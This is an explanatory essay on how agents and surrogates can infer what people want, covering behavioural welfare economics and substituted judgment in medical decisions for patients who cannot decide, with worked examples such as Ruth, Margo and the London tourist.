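An anonymous donation needs more careful thought, because someone else could make it with their own money or with the donor's. Suppose a woman gives $200 a year for eye operations without telling anyone, and her son takes over her bills when she falls ill. He can ask whether she would be content if a stranger gave $200, and whether she would be content if he sent $200 of her money.

If she cares about the patients, she will welcome both the stranger's gift and her son's payment, although the stranger's gift is no reason to stop her own while other patients are still waiting. If she believes she owes part of her income to people worse off than she is, her son's payment meets that obligation but the stranger's gift doesn't. In either case she would want the money to arrive even if she never heard about it, so her son should send it. Keeping the $200 and telling her he had sent it would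 not give her what she wants. But if she gives because she enjoys giving, a payment he makes without her knowledge won't give her that enjoyment, and he would do better to bring her the form to sign.

The first question can mislead an agent acting for a woman who wants to visit a sick friend. She wants her friend to have company and would be glad if others came too, but she also wants to go herself, and nobody can do that for her. That wish would remain even if the agent made the decision for her. If he cancelled her train and sent a cheerful colleague, she would still have wanted to be there. An agent who noticed only that another visitor wouldn't satisfy her might class her wish with the guest's embarrassment and wrongly assume that it lapses once she has no decision to make. The agent can act for her by clearing her diary and booking the ticket.

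The second question splits in the same way. She would want her friend to have company even if she never found out about it, but she can hardly visit him without knowing. For the visit, the question becomes whether a false memory of it would do as well, a small version of Nozick's experience machine. If she says no, she wants to have been with him, not only to feel that she was.

Sometimes neither question has a clear answer. The brother who promised never to sell the wood may have wanted to keep his word, to protect the trees, or to do what his father wished. If a trustee takes over the wood, the brother can no longer break his promise by selling it, but he may think the promise also obliges him to stop the trustee from selling. He may never have asked himself which of the three aims he cares about, because while he owned the wood, all three required him not to sell it.

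People may also misjudge their own answers to the second question. To imagine that the operations never take place and that she never finds out, a donor has to think about the cancelled operations. She may dislike the idea because it upsets her now. Her answer is still some evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't completely separate the patients' fate from her feelings about it.

We can ask whether someone would still want a thing if she never knew about it, but this question fails when what she wants is knowledge. The cousin who asked for an honest opinion of her singing has no use for one she never hears, so the answer is no. A friend who took this to mean that she cared only about her feelings would tell her that she sings beautifully, whatever he thought of her singing.

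## Telling mistakes from preferences

An American visiting London looks left, sees an empty road and steps off the kerb in front of a bus coming from his right. Bernheim and Rangel note in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) that many American visitors to Britain are hurt or killed this way. The man chose to step out, but respecting that choice doesn't serve him. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim says he would pull such a man back, and bets that the man would thank him.

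Unlike the woman who pays for eye operations, the tourist doesn't know what he is choosing. His case is easy because we can assume that he wants to cross the road alive. Usually an agent has to use the same behaviour to work out both what a person wants and where she has gone wrong. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim points out that this is circular.

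### When choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose that *x* is better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. We can apply this rule without first deciding which choices are mistakes. Suppose a diner takes whichever of fruit and cake the waiter mentions first, but never chooses to go without when either is available. The rule then ranks both fruit and cake above nothing, but doesn't rank one above the other.

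| What the waiter offers, in order | What the diner takes |
|---|---|
| Fruit, cake or nothing | Fruit |
| Cake, fruit or nothing | Cake |
| Fruit or nothing | Fruit |
| Cake or nothing | Cake |

The diner never goes without dessert when he could have fruit or cake, so the rule ranks both above nothing. But he sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the rule doesn't rank those two against each other. A friend ordering for him should get him one of them, but the rule gives no reason to pick either in particular. His choices conflict, but that doesn't mean he is indifferent between the two. The same approach can give a range of values. If the least a woman would accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how someone asks her, the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

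The rule never ranks options in a circle, even when a person's choices do. Suppose a shopper takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple, but takes the apple when offered all three. She has then taken an apple when she could have had a plum, so the rule doesn't rank the plum above the apple. The same reasoning applies to any group of fruits. The rule ranks one fruit above another only if she never takes the lower one when the higher one is available. She has to take something when offered the whole group, so the rule can't rank any of the others above the fruit she takes, whereas in a circle every fruit would have another above it.

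Bernheim later showed that the rule gives the only ranking that meets three requirements: it has no circles, it puts *x* above *y* whenever she never takes *y* with *x* available, and it never puts another option on the menu above one she chose. A ranking must include every comparison the rule makes to meet the second requirement, and any extra comparison would violate the third by putting some option above one that she took when both were available.

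Because the rule never overrules a choice, one odd choice can leave it unable to rank two options. The tourist stepped in front of the bus when he could have waited, so the rule can't rank waiting above stepping out. It would also rank an even split above having everything, both for the selfish Norma and for the generous one. Bernheim and Rangel treat who does the choosing as a circumstance of the decision, like the order of the menu, and not as part of what the person gets. Their rule can therefore deal with conflicting choices, but it doesn't solve the non-comparability problem.

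### Leaving out choices based on a misunderstanding

To handle the tourist's case, Bernheim and Rangel disregard choices that a person makes while mistaken about the options. In one of their examples, a man picks one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If he had to read that part in a dark room, they would follow the choice he made after only listening.

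Bernheim's later paper gives a fuller test. Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she picks it. Her belief about the options conflicts with information she had, which Bernheim calls "characterization failure". Her choice is a mistake if, in addition, she would have picked the red box had she remembered correctly. The bad memory alone doesn't prove this, because she may also like pears better than apples, and would then have picked the yellow box anyway.

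An agent can find out whether her choice was a mistake by asking her what she thinks is in the boxes and then letting her look. He doesn't need a theory of her memory, or even to know that she was expecting bananas. He also doesn't rely on regret, because if she opens the yellow box and wishes she had picked the red one, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she thought the yellow box had bananas in it, he has learned that she misunderstood. The tourist's step into the road also counts as a mistake, because he thought the road was clear and would have stopped if he had seen the bus. Once we exclude that step from the evidence about his preferences, waiting ranks above stepping out.

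Someone acting for another person needs a slightly wider test than this. Suppose a stranger had told Tony that Pizza Vesuvio was closed. Tony's belief would fit the information he had, so on Bernheim's wording he wouldn't have mischaracterised anything. A friend who knew it was open should still book a table there.

Whether the test helps with the diner depends on why he takes the first dessert. If he stops listening after hearing it, he doesn't know there is another, and the friend can find out which he wants by showing him both. But if he has heard the whole list and still takes whatever came first, he hasn't misunderstood the menu, and the test leaves fruit and cake unranked.

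### Choosing with better information

Another approach is to infer what people want from the choices they make when they are best informed. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried this with light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb used a quarter of the electricity of a traditional incandescent one and lasted about eight times as long, saving its owner around $5 a year. Yet in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them. Perhaps people didn't realise how much they could save, or they disliked the bulbs.

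In an experiment on a nationally representative online platform, Allcott and Taubinsky had people choose between fluorescent and incandescent bulbs at a range of prices. They then gave a randomly selected group information about energy costs, and people chose again. At market prices, the information raised the fluorescent bulbs' share of purchases by about 12 percentage points. People had initially been willing to pay $2.90 more for a fluorescent bulb than for an incandescent, and the information raised the amount they would pay for a fluorescent by $2.30 on average.

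If the informed choices are right, some people had been making a mistake, and Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that a subsidy of about $3 would roughly correct for it. But many people who had chosen incandescent bulbs would still pay substantially more for them after learning what they cost to run. By the paper's calculation, which leaves out pollution, a ban would have hurt these people more than it helped the uninformed. Someone buying bulbs for an uncle therefore shouldn't assume he is confused just because a fluorescent bulb would save him about $40 over its life, since he may know this and dislike the light.

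The approach works only if the information corrects people's misunderstandings completely and doesn't affect their choices in any other way. Allcott and Taubinsky call this the "pure nudge" assumption and consider it perhaps the greatest weakness of their method. The experiment understated people's mistakes if some didn't take the information in, and overstated them if some felt that the researchers wanted them to buy the efficient bulb. In a second experiment, in the shops of a large home-improvement retailer, information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought. This suggests that the mistake may be smaller in ordinary shopping, but it doesn't show that the online result was wrong, because shoppers in the second experiment had other information and more distractions.

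A study of financial education by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi shows how teaching can change people's choices without improving them. Bernheim compares two investments. One invests $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 24. Someone who would pay less for the first, and who fails a test on compound interest, has probably misunderstood it, so an adviser should go by what she would pay for the second. The lessons in the study improved people's understanding of compound interest and moved their valuations in the expected direction. But people were responding to the motivational parts of the lessons, not the substance, and on the whole their decisions were no better.

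It can also be unclear in which setting people are better informed. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when a shop's price labels include sales tax than when the till adds it, and assumed that the mistakes happen when the labels leave it out. Bernheim objects that shoppers in Chetty, Looney and Kroft's own survey knew about the tax. The labels may have reminded shoppers of a tax they had forgotten, or may have put them off by making them think about giving money to the government. The drop in purchases doesn't show which happened.

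Many conflicts don't involve missing facts. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira imagines that Norah chooses an apple for next week's snack, but picks a Snickers bar when offered the choice again a week later. She knows what both snacks are on both days. In the experiment behind this example, between 62% and 82% of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were. Economists who trust cool deliberation would give Norah the apple. Bernheim wonders whether economists who prefer the long view are just workaholics who think everyone should be like them. He argues that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds are more likely to regret working too hard than too little.

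### Asking her to confirm the choice

Ferreira would ask Norah. She confirms an earlier choice if, when someone has to judge what is good for her, she would want herself to make it again in the same circumstances. Suppose that after both days she says she would want to choose the Snickers whenever she faced the decision. The approaches then give three different answers:

| Approach | Choices that count | Conclusion |
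|---|---|---|
| Rank only what she never reverses | Both | No ranking |
| Trust deliberate choices | The apple | The apple is better |
| Trust confirmed choices | The Snickers | The Snickers is better |

Confirmation is useful when someone's preferences have changed. Suppose Norah used to order pork chops but turned against them because animals suffer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would still count her old orders, so it couldn't rank the vegetarian roast above the pork chops. But she no longer confirms those orders, so a friend can order her the roast. Ferreira also argues that respecting a person means respecting the choices she wants respected, which may not be all of her choices.

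Asking people what they want can reveal a conflict that their choices alone don't show. Ferreira notes that in surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose in 28% of cases. A smoker, for example, may smoke every day and still want to stop. Because her choices conflict with what she says she wants, Ferreira draws no conclusion about whether smoking or quitting is better for her. He would not ban smoking, but he would offer her free appointments with a specialist.

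What people say they want can depend on when they are asked. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah loved the theatre last Wednesday, but today she has a hangover and says she wouldn't want to go. A friend should leave her at home today, but may be wrong to leave her out next week. Hindsight can also mislead. A traveller who insured her luggage and lost nothing may wish she had kept the money, though the insurance was sensible when she bought it. Bernheim objects that relying on regret favours the later point of view for no good reason. Ferreira suggests giving people information and impartial advice, and asking the question in more than one way. This should help in cases like the luggage insurance, but it can't show what someone will want later.

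The selfish Norma would confirm that she wants to split the money, because the question is what she would want herself to *choose*. Her confirmation may show that the choice wasn't a mistake, but it doesn't show that she wants an agent to copy it.

### Is there a consistent chooser inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the diner may have no settled ranking of fruit and cake for the order of the menu to interfere with. Economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices, they say, imagine a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, and have given little reason to believe in him. Even without haste or inattention, the diner might still want the dessert he heard about first, because hearing about it is what makes him want it. In that case he has made no error, and there is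 no hidden preference for an economist to uncover.

Bernheim agrees with much of this. He thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they need to, such as when making a choice or answering a question, and that the weights can vary with the circumstances. On this view, "true preferences" are a fiction, though sometimes a useful one. The objection doesn't undermine his method, because the method tests whether a person has the facts right. Norma can be wrong about what is in a box even if she has no fixed ranking of fruit. Bernheim accepts that there may be no answer when a person's informed choices conflict.

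Other economists assume that there is a single ranking and try to find it with as few further assumptions as possible. Bernheim cites Goldin and Reck, who show that economists can recover preferences if the process that turns them into choices meets some weak conditions. For example, if coming first on the menu can only make a dessert more attractive, a woman who takes fruit even when the waiter mentions it second must like fruit better. But we can't infer from this what our diner prefers, because he always follows the order. Bernheim also doubts that we have good grounds for assuming a single ranking.

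The objection is strong against a friend who claims to know which dessert the diner really wants, but weak in the tourist's case, because someone can want to avoid a bus without having a complete and consistent ranking of everything.

### One man's behaviour, many possible aims

We say the tourist wanted to cross safely and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody could establish this just by watching him, even for his whole life. They were interested in software that infers people's preferences from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any observer.

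They describe a person by his aims, *R*, which give a score to each action in each situation, and by a planner, *p*, which turns aims into behaviour and contains all his biases and errors. A pairing fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *π* is what he would do in every possible situation. They assume the observer already knows *π*, so watching him for longer can't help.

Any aims can be made to fit. One possible planner produces the tourist's actual behaviour whatever he wants, and we can pair it with a love of buses or a terror of them. Some of the pairings that fit him are:

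| What he wants | How he turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| To cross roads safely | Sensibly, except that he looks the wrong way in Britain |
| To do exactly what he does at every moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed script |
| To be run over | He always does what would suit someone with the opposite aim |

If the last account is right, he has spent his life in America trying and failing to get run over, and he almost succeeded in London.

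This result goes further than Kőszegi and Rabin's, which holds even for people who make no mistakes. If we allow for mistakes of any kind, Norma's choices don't even show that, when she has to decide, splitting the money is better for her than keeping it.

The obvious reply is that a sensible observer would pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pairing. Any pairing that fits the tourist already contains his behaviour, because running the planner on the aims produces it. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into "he wants exactly what he does" or "he wants nothing". If *c* is the length of those extra lines, then

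length of such a pairing ≤ length of the simplest pairing that fits + *c*

So these accounts are always among the simplest. The account in which he wants to be run over is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses his aims and the planner. If −*p* is the planner that does what *p* would do given the opposite aims, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the behaviour is the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complicated than its absurd rivals, since it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include this difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming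 language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. But in any reasonable language, the reversed account would be almost as short, so simplicity could not rule it out.

We can still be confident about what the tourist wants. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, which the paper calls "normative assumptions". Even to treat the tourist's thanks as evidence of what he wants, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. Thanking someone is also behaviour, and a man who wanted to be run over but always acted against his aims would say thank you too.

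A common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. Bernheim and colleagues used a version of this assumption to estimate the weight of guilt in the sharing games. The assumption works badly when people repeatedly make the same error. An observer who relied on it and saw the tourist look left at every kerb in London would mistake his error for a preference for looking left.

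If we assume something about what a person wants, we can also identify his errors. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a man will pay less to bet on heads after a fair coin has come up heads several times. If we assume that he cares only about the money, we can infer that he wrongly thinks tails has become more likely. Without this assumption, we couldn't rule out that he has grown tired of heads.

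Bernheim also assumes that a person would act on a real preference in at least some setting, which helps rule out the more absurd accounts. If a man never orders salad, an economist could claim that he really prefers it but that habit always stops him. Bernheim won't accept this unless the man would order salad in some setting where the habit didn't affect him. By the same standard, we can dismiss the idea that the tourist wants to be run over, because he never acts on such a wish in any setting.

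This still leaves the possibility that he wants exactly what he does, first to step out while the road looks clear and then to jump back once he sees the bus. To reject it, we have to assume that seeing the bus changed what he knew but not his aim. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption about the bus, but it is much less obvious that the order of a menu changes only what the diner notices and not what he wants to eat.

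## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient which treatment she wants, the way a friend can ask the diner which dessert he wants. Hospitals face this problem every day. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47% of adults over 65 needed someone else to decide for them within two days of going into hospital.

Most laws on surrogate decisions give the surrogate three standards to apply in order. If the patient left instructions that cover the situation, the surrogate follows them. If she didn't, he makes a substituted judgment, which usually means working out what she would have decided. If he knows too little about her to do this, or if she has never been able to make such decisions, he does what is in her best interests.

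The patient's instructions and substituted judgment come before best interests because doctors must normally let patients make their own decisions, even unwise ones. On the usual view, a patient keeps this claim after she loses the ability to decide. The best interests standard rests on the duty to do people good, and surrogates applying it have traditionally asked what a reasonable person would want, such as less pain or a fuller recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can be too crude. A child who can't weigh up two operations may still love painting, and only one of the operations may leave her able to hold a brush. A surrogate who cares about her interests has to see the operations from her point of view, even though she has never made a decision that he could reconstruct.

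Few patients leave instructions, so much depends on substituted judgment, which began as a way to decide how to use a person's money. In the early nineteenth century, English courts could spend the property of someone who had lost his mind only for his own benefit. Phillips and Wendler describe *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), in which this rule was an obstacle to helping a man's needy relatives, even though he would clearly have wanted them to have the money. The courts began to consider how such people would have wanted to use their property. American courts applied the idea to medical cases in the 1970s, and in *Saikewicz* (1977) the court described it as making the decision the patient would have made. This wording, which became standard, changed the question from what the person would have wanted to what the patient would have chosen.

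### A refusal she would be glad to see ignored

Suppose a widow called Ruth is unconscious after a stroke. Her doctors expect her to wake, and six months in a rehabilitation unit would give her a good chance of walking and speaking again. The stay would also use up most of her two children's savings. Ruth left no instructions, but everyone who knows her is sure she would refuse. She climbed the stairs on a bad hip for four years because she wouldn't let her children buy her a stairlift. Then they installed one while she was away. She scolded them, used it every day and told her sister that she had never felt so loved.

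Ruth's daughter Helen has to decide for her. Like the father who would have told his children not to give up work to nurse him, Ruth would refuse the treatment if asked, but would probably want her children to pay for it anyway.

Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, say that substituted judgment tends to equate what a person would have wanted with what she would have consented to. They question this because a person's wants may not settle which option she would choose. The problem is worse in Ruth's case because what she wants conflicts with what she would choose. Egonsson (2010), in *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, also separates consent from preference, and argues that which matters more can depend on why we follow the standard. A surrogate whose chief virtue is respect may reach a different answer from one whose chief virtue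 is care.

A patient may also want his surrogate to choose differently than he would have chosen for himself. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who would have had his own ventilator removed, but who might prefer his surrogate to leave it on if removing it would burden her with guilt. Deciding as he would have decided ignores the fact that she now has to make the decision.

Helen still needs to know why her mother would refuse. Ruth may hate to be the one who takes her children's money, in which case her delight in the stairlift is a good guide to how she would feel about the care. But she may want the savings to pay for her grandchildren's education, no matter who makes the decision. Six months of care costs far more than a stairlift, so her delight in the stairlift doesn't prove that she would welcome the care.

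The question of what Ruth would have chosen can also be read in several ways. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, point out that the usual formula doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be. He could picture her just before she lost the ability to decide, but her judgment may have been failing by then. He could picture her at her sharpest, but that may have been decades ago. He could picture her as she usually was, but a patient who was mildly depressed for most of their life might not decide anything. He could picture an ideally rational version of her, but that person never existed, so it is hard to see how following her choice respects the real patient.

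This objection is different from the objection that surrogates often guess wrong, which *Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014) rejects as a reason to give up the standard. Even a surrogate who knew Ruth's character perfectly would have to decide which version of Ruth to consult and imagine the conversation with her. She would refuse at once if she were alone with a consent form, but with both children at her bedside begging her to accept, she might give in the third time they asked and be relieved that they had kept on.

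### Why a hypothetical refusal isn't a refusal

If Helen refuses the treatment because her mother, Ruth, would have refused it, she may feel that Ruth has made the refusal. Broström and Johansson (2007) argue in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* that the reasons for respecting people's actual decisions don't apply to decisions they would have made.

People like running their own lives and resent being overruled, but an unconscious patient feels neither pleasure nor resentment about who decides. People also tend to know what is good for them, partly from experience they can't put into words, which is a reason to ask them. A surrogate who guesses at their choice doesn't have that experience, and his guess about what Ruth would choose may be no better than his guess about what would be good for her.

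Being responsible for one's decisions may also be part of a good life. Broström and Johansson answer that nobody becomes responsible for a decision merely because she would have made it. They are discussing the benefits of responsibility, but the same applies to its burdens. If Ruth would refuse because she couldn't bear to be the one who spent her children's savings, refusing on her behalf protects her from a responsibility she can't have, because Helen is now deciding.

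A defender of the standard could say that deciding for oneself is good in itself, and that following a hypothetical choice preserves a weaker form of that good. Broström and Johansson reply that coming close to something good can be worth nothing, as when someone sings almost in tune. They add that if a doctor acted on his prediction of a conscious patient's choice instead of asking her, we would call him paternalistic. They think it odd to count acting on such a prediction as a weaker form of self-government when it looks like the opposite.

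Broström and Johansson's point about paternalism proves less than they suggest. The doctor does wrong because he could have asked the patient but substitutes his guess for her answer. When she can't answer, there is no answer for his guess to replace. His guess may still have no value as self-government, but the comparison doesn't show this. They claim only to have put the burden of proof on the other side.

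They suggest some other reasons for asking what a patient would have decided. One practical reason is that surrogates who try to do what is best may fall back on conventional ideas of a good life, and imagining the patient's decision makes them think about her in particular. If this is why Helen should ask, she no longer needs the question once she remembers the stairlift, and she should pay for the treatment if it is good for Ruth.

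Another reason is to honour the patient, as a family does by choosing a hymn that a dead man would have liked. The dead man isn't governing himself, but the choice shows that they knew him. Helen could honour her mother's lifelong refusal to be a burden by declining the treatment, or show gratitude for it by insisting on the treatment. Broström and Johansson also think that a surrogate with this kind of purpose may not need to find the exact decision the patient would have made, and that avoiding one the patient would never have made may be enough. This looser rule doesn't help Helen, because Ruth would never have decided to spend her children's savings on herself but might well be happy that they did.

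### Choices a patient is disposed to make

In *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account*, Andersson and colleagues (2018) defend hypothetical choices and extend them to patients who have never made a choice, such as premature babies. They limit the account to people who will become conscious if treatment succeeds.

Andersson and colleagues start from the philosopher Hawkins's principle that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds well to it then, or would if she were aware of it. They think this gives the least puzzling explanation of how an unconscious patient can have interests, provided that she will also respond to the thing one day. Some of her interests concern how her life goes as a whole, and anyone able to have interests of that kind could also make choices. So if a patient has interests now because of how she would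 respond if she were conscious, she also has "dispositional" choices now because of what she would choose. A newborn can have both, and what a patient did in the past is only evidence of what her dispositional choices are.

The argument shows at most that it makes sense to talk about a baby's choices, not what those choices are. A baby has no past decisions, so if a surrogate attributes his own opinions to her, nothing in her life can show that he is wrong. Andersson and colleagues accept that finding out may be very hard, but think that picturing the patient as someone who chooses will help surrogates keep to her perspective.

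The account supports two answers in Ruth's case. The surrogate considers what the patient would have reason to choose if she could, knowing her past preferences and what living with each treatment would be like. If Ruth's reluctance to take her children's money is one of her reasons, she would refuse. But she would be glad once she woke up and saw what her children had done, so the treatment can be good for her under the principle about interests. Andersson and colleagues let the surrogate think of the patient either as a chooser or as someone with interests, whichever better keeps his attention on her. That is harmless only when both descriptions lead to the same treatment. Helen would need to know which description takes priority when they conflict, and Andersson and colleagues don't specify this.

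### The life the patient valued

Phillips and Wendler keep the name "substituted judgment" but change the surrogate's task. Under their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. People usually decide in line with their values, so what she would have decided is a useful rule of thumb except when that decision would go against her values.

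They imagine an unconscious patient who needs antibiotics through a drip but has always refused needles. If her religion taught that needles violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline the drip. But if she was afraid of needles, thought the fear was silly and wished she could overcome it, her refusals give the surrogate no reason to withhold the drug. Similarly, if a patient always misjudged risks, a surrogate doesn't respect him by misjudging them in the same way.

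Phillips and Wendler distinguish between two ways of respecting a person's autonomy. One is to leave her decisions alone, however she makes them. Nobody can do this for a patient who is unable to decide and left no instructions. In their example, doctors who leave an injured man on a trolley in the corridor haven't interfered with him, but they haven't respected him either. The other is to help a person's life follow her own idea of how it should go, which remains possible when she is unconscious.

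The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues instead that the surrogate should continue the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler reply with the example of a man who loved his family but lost his temper under stress, ignored them when making medical decisions, and always apologised afterwards. Continuing his life as he led it would mean ignoring his family again, though he had wanted to stop.

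Helen therefore has to find out what kind of life Ruth valued. If Ruth was ashamed of her stubbornness and wished she could accept help, her refusals are like the fear of needles and Helen should pay. If Ruth held it as a principle that parents mustn't live off their children, the case looks more like the religious objection. The case is harder if Ruth was proud of never asking for anything but loved it when people gave her things. Since Ruth isn't asking, Helen can pay without spoiling the life Ruth valued. The approach allows this because it doesn't require Helen to work out what Ruth would decide. It also allows for more than one acceptable decision where Ruth's values don't settle the matter, as when someone could happily eat at any of five favourite restaurants.

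The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Ho Mun Chan doubt that the endorsed life approach differs much from the usual standard. Phillips and Wendler's reply, *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (2015), quotes Dresser's view that most surrogates and doctors will respond to roughly the same concerns whichever version they follow. She may be right about most cases. But in Ruth's case the usual wording favours refusal, while the endorsed life approach can favour treatment, so a hospital's instructions could change what Helen does.

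### Borrowing the patient's values

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes that the surrogate ask, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" instead of trying to reproduce the patient's reasoning. The surrogate then doesn't have to choose which past version of the patient to imagine making the decision.

The paper's example is Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for rational inquiry and for his family. Late in life he became so anxious that he avoided even small decisions. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. In his prime, Phil would probably have wanted the doctors to turn off the respirator, but in his anxious years he would probably have been too frightened to agree. His daughter doesn't have to choose between the two Phils, because she can imagine caring about what he cared about and reason with her own calmer mind.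 She decides to stop the respirator.

The paper defines values as strong and lasting desires for things that a person wants for their own sake, won't trade for a substitute, and uses to plan and justify what she does. Values change less often than passing preferences. The method still needs a way to tell Phil's values from his symptoms. According to the paper, if he had come to value security above everything else, his daughter might have to decide differently.

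Ruth's values are hard for Helen to adopt because they refer to Ruth herself. Ruth cares about not taking money from her children. If Helen adopts this value as "Ruth must not cost her children money", she will refuse the treatment. If she adopts it as "I mustn't take from the people I love", she has no reason to refuse, because she would be giving her own money to her mother. If she took on Ruth's generosity, she might even spend everything she had on her mother. Under the standard, Helen must use her mother's values, but she also has to decide how they apply to someone in a different position.

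### Margo and her earlier wish

All these accounts are meant for patients who left no instructions, but some patients do leave them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with serious and permanent dementia who seemed happy. Suppose that years earlier, when she was well, she had asked doctors not to treat any life-threatening illness if she became demented. She now has an illness that will kill her without treatment, and she says she wants to be treated.

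Broström and Johansson's objections to hypothetical choices don't apply to Margo's earlier decision, because she actually made it. The question is whether that decision should still govern her now that she has forgotten her reasons.

Dworkin thought it should. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests in having what one cares about become a reality. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved as a child if she can no longer enjoy them. But a sailor who cared about preserving his wooden boat has an interest in its survival even after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical interest. Dworkin argued that it remains one of her most important interests even though she can no longer understand it. On his view, she has lost the standing to replace it because she can no longer act from convictions or a sense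 of who she is.

Dresser replied that a surrogate can affect only the current patient's present and future, and that satisfying interests she no longer has does her no good. Dresser also suggested that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that the patient is a different person from the woman she was before, who would then have no right to decide for her.

The sailor's boat is a fair answer to the first of these arguments, since people do care about things they will never experience. But it doesn't show that such an interest should prevail when the person who once held it now wants something else, and saving the boat doesn't require anyone to die. The argument from identity has odd consequences too. If Margo were literally a new person, her children would have lost their mother and her old friends would be visiting a stranger. Phillips and Wendler think brain damage very rarely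 destroys one person while leaving enough of a mind for another to appear.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that a patient needs certain abilities before her present interests can overrule her earlier ones, but she thinks Dworkin required too much. In her view, he failed to separate the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still think her family matters, even if she is too confused to organise a visit. Jaworska argues that such a woman keeps her authority as long as she can value things, and that a surrogate should help her do what she can't manage alone. If Margo enjoys her days and also still values some things, Jaworska would favour treating her.

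The case is harder if Margo enjoys things but no longer values anything. Jaworska argues that even then her interest in staying alive can outweigh her earlier wish, because a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while death takes everything she has now. Someone who sees dementia as a humiliation may think the damage is greater. The balance also depends on how much the earlier wish mattered to her. Jaworska gives the example of a patient who wanted to die only to avoid complicating relations with relatives she didn't much care for.

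That example raises Ruth's problem again, because a person can write an instruction for the same reason she would refuse a stairlift. If Margo asked for no treatment because she couldn't bear the thought of living without her intellect, her reason doesn't depend on who decides. If she wanted to spare her children the cost of her care, she may have hoped they would disregard the instruction. The form records her choice, but not her reason unless she explained it.

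Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, put cases like Margo's to 1,445 Americans aged 51 or under. Some imagined themselves as the patient, some a close friend and some a stranger called Robin. These are the results when the patient had earlier refused treatment but, with advanced Alzheimer's disease, was happy and wanted it:

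| Patient | Would treat her, as she now wishes | Think she is still her "true self" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 75% |
| A close friend | 77% | 70% |
| The respondent | 59% | 51% |

Most respondents followed the patient's present wish, against the usual order of standards. In the opposite story, where the patient had once asked for treatment but was now depressed and refused it, most respected the refusal, so reluctance to let someone die doesn't fully explain their choices. But they were more willing to set aside someone else's earlier wish than their own.

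The comparison between self and stranger isn't quite fair. Respondents chose their own earlier wish, so those who refused treatment for themselves presumably believed in refusing it. The researchers assigned the stranger's wish at random, so many respondents were judging an instruction they would not have written themselves. Part of the gap may therefore arise only because people stand by opinions they hold. Even so, anyone who writes an instruction like Margo's has some reason to doubt that her friends will carry it out.

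### The English and United Nations rules

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to act in her best interests. Under section 4, the surrogate must consider, as far as he can reasonably find out, her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote when she had capacity. He must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she could make one, and any other factors she would be likely to consider. He therefore can't simply ask what a reasonable person would want.

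So the surrogate has to work through much of a substituted judgment, but the result doesn't bind him. Section 4 also doesn't rank these considerations. For Ruth, he would have to consider both the refusal she would have given and her feelings about the stairlift, and for Margo, both what she wrote and what she says now.

But Margo's instruction might take the decision away from him. Under other sections of the Act, a valid refusal made in advance binds doctors if it covers the treatment. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must have put the refusal in writing, signed it in front of a witness and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk. The refusal fails if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Her lawyers could argue about whether asking for treatment counts as inconsistent when the woman asking has dementia.

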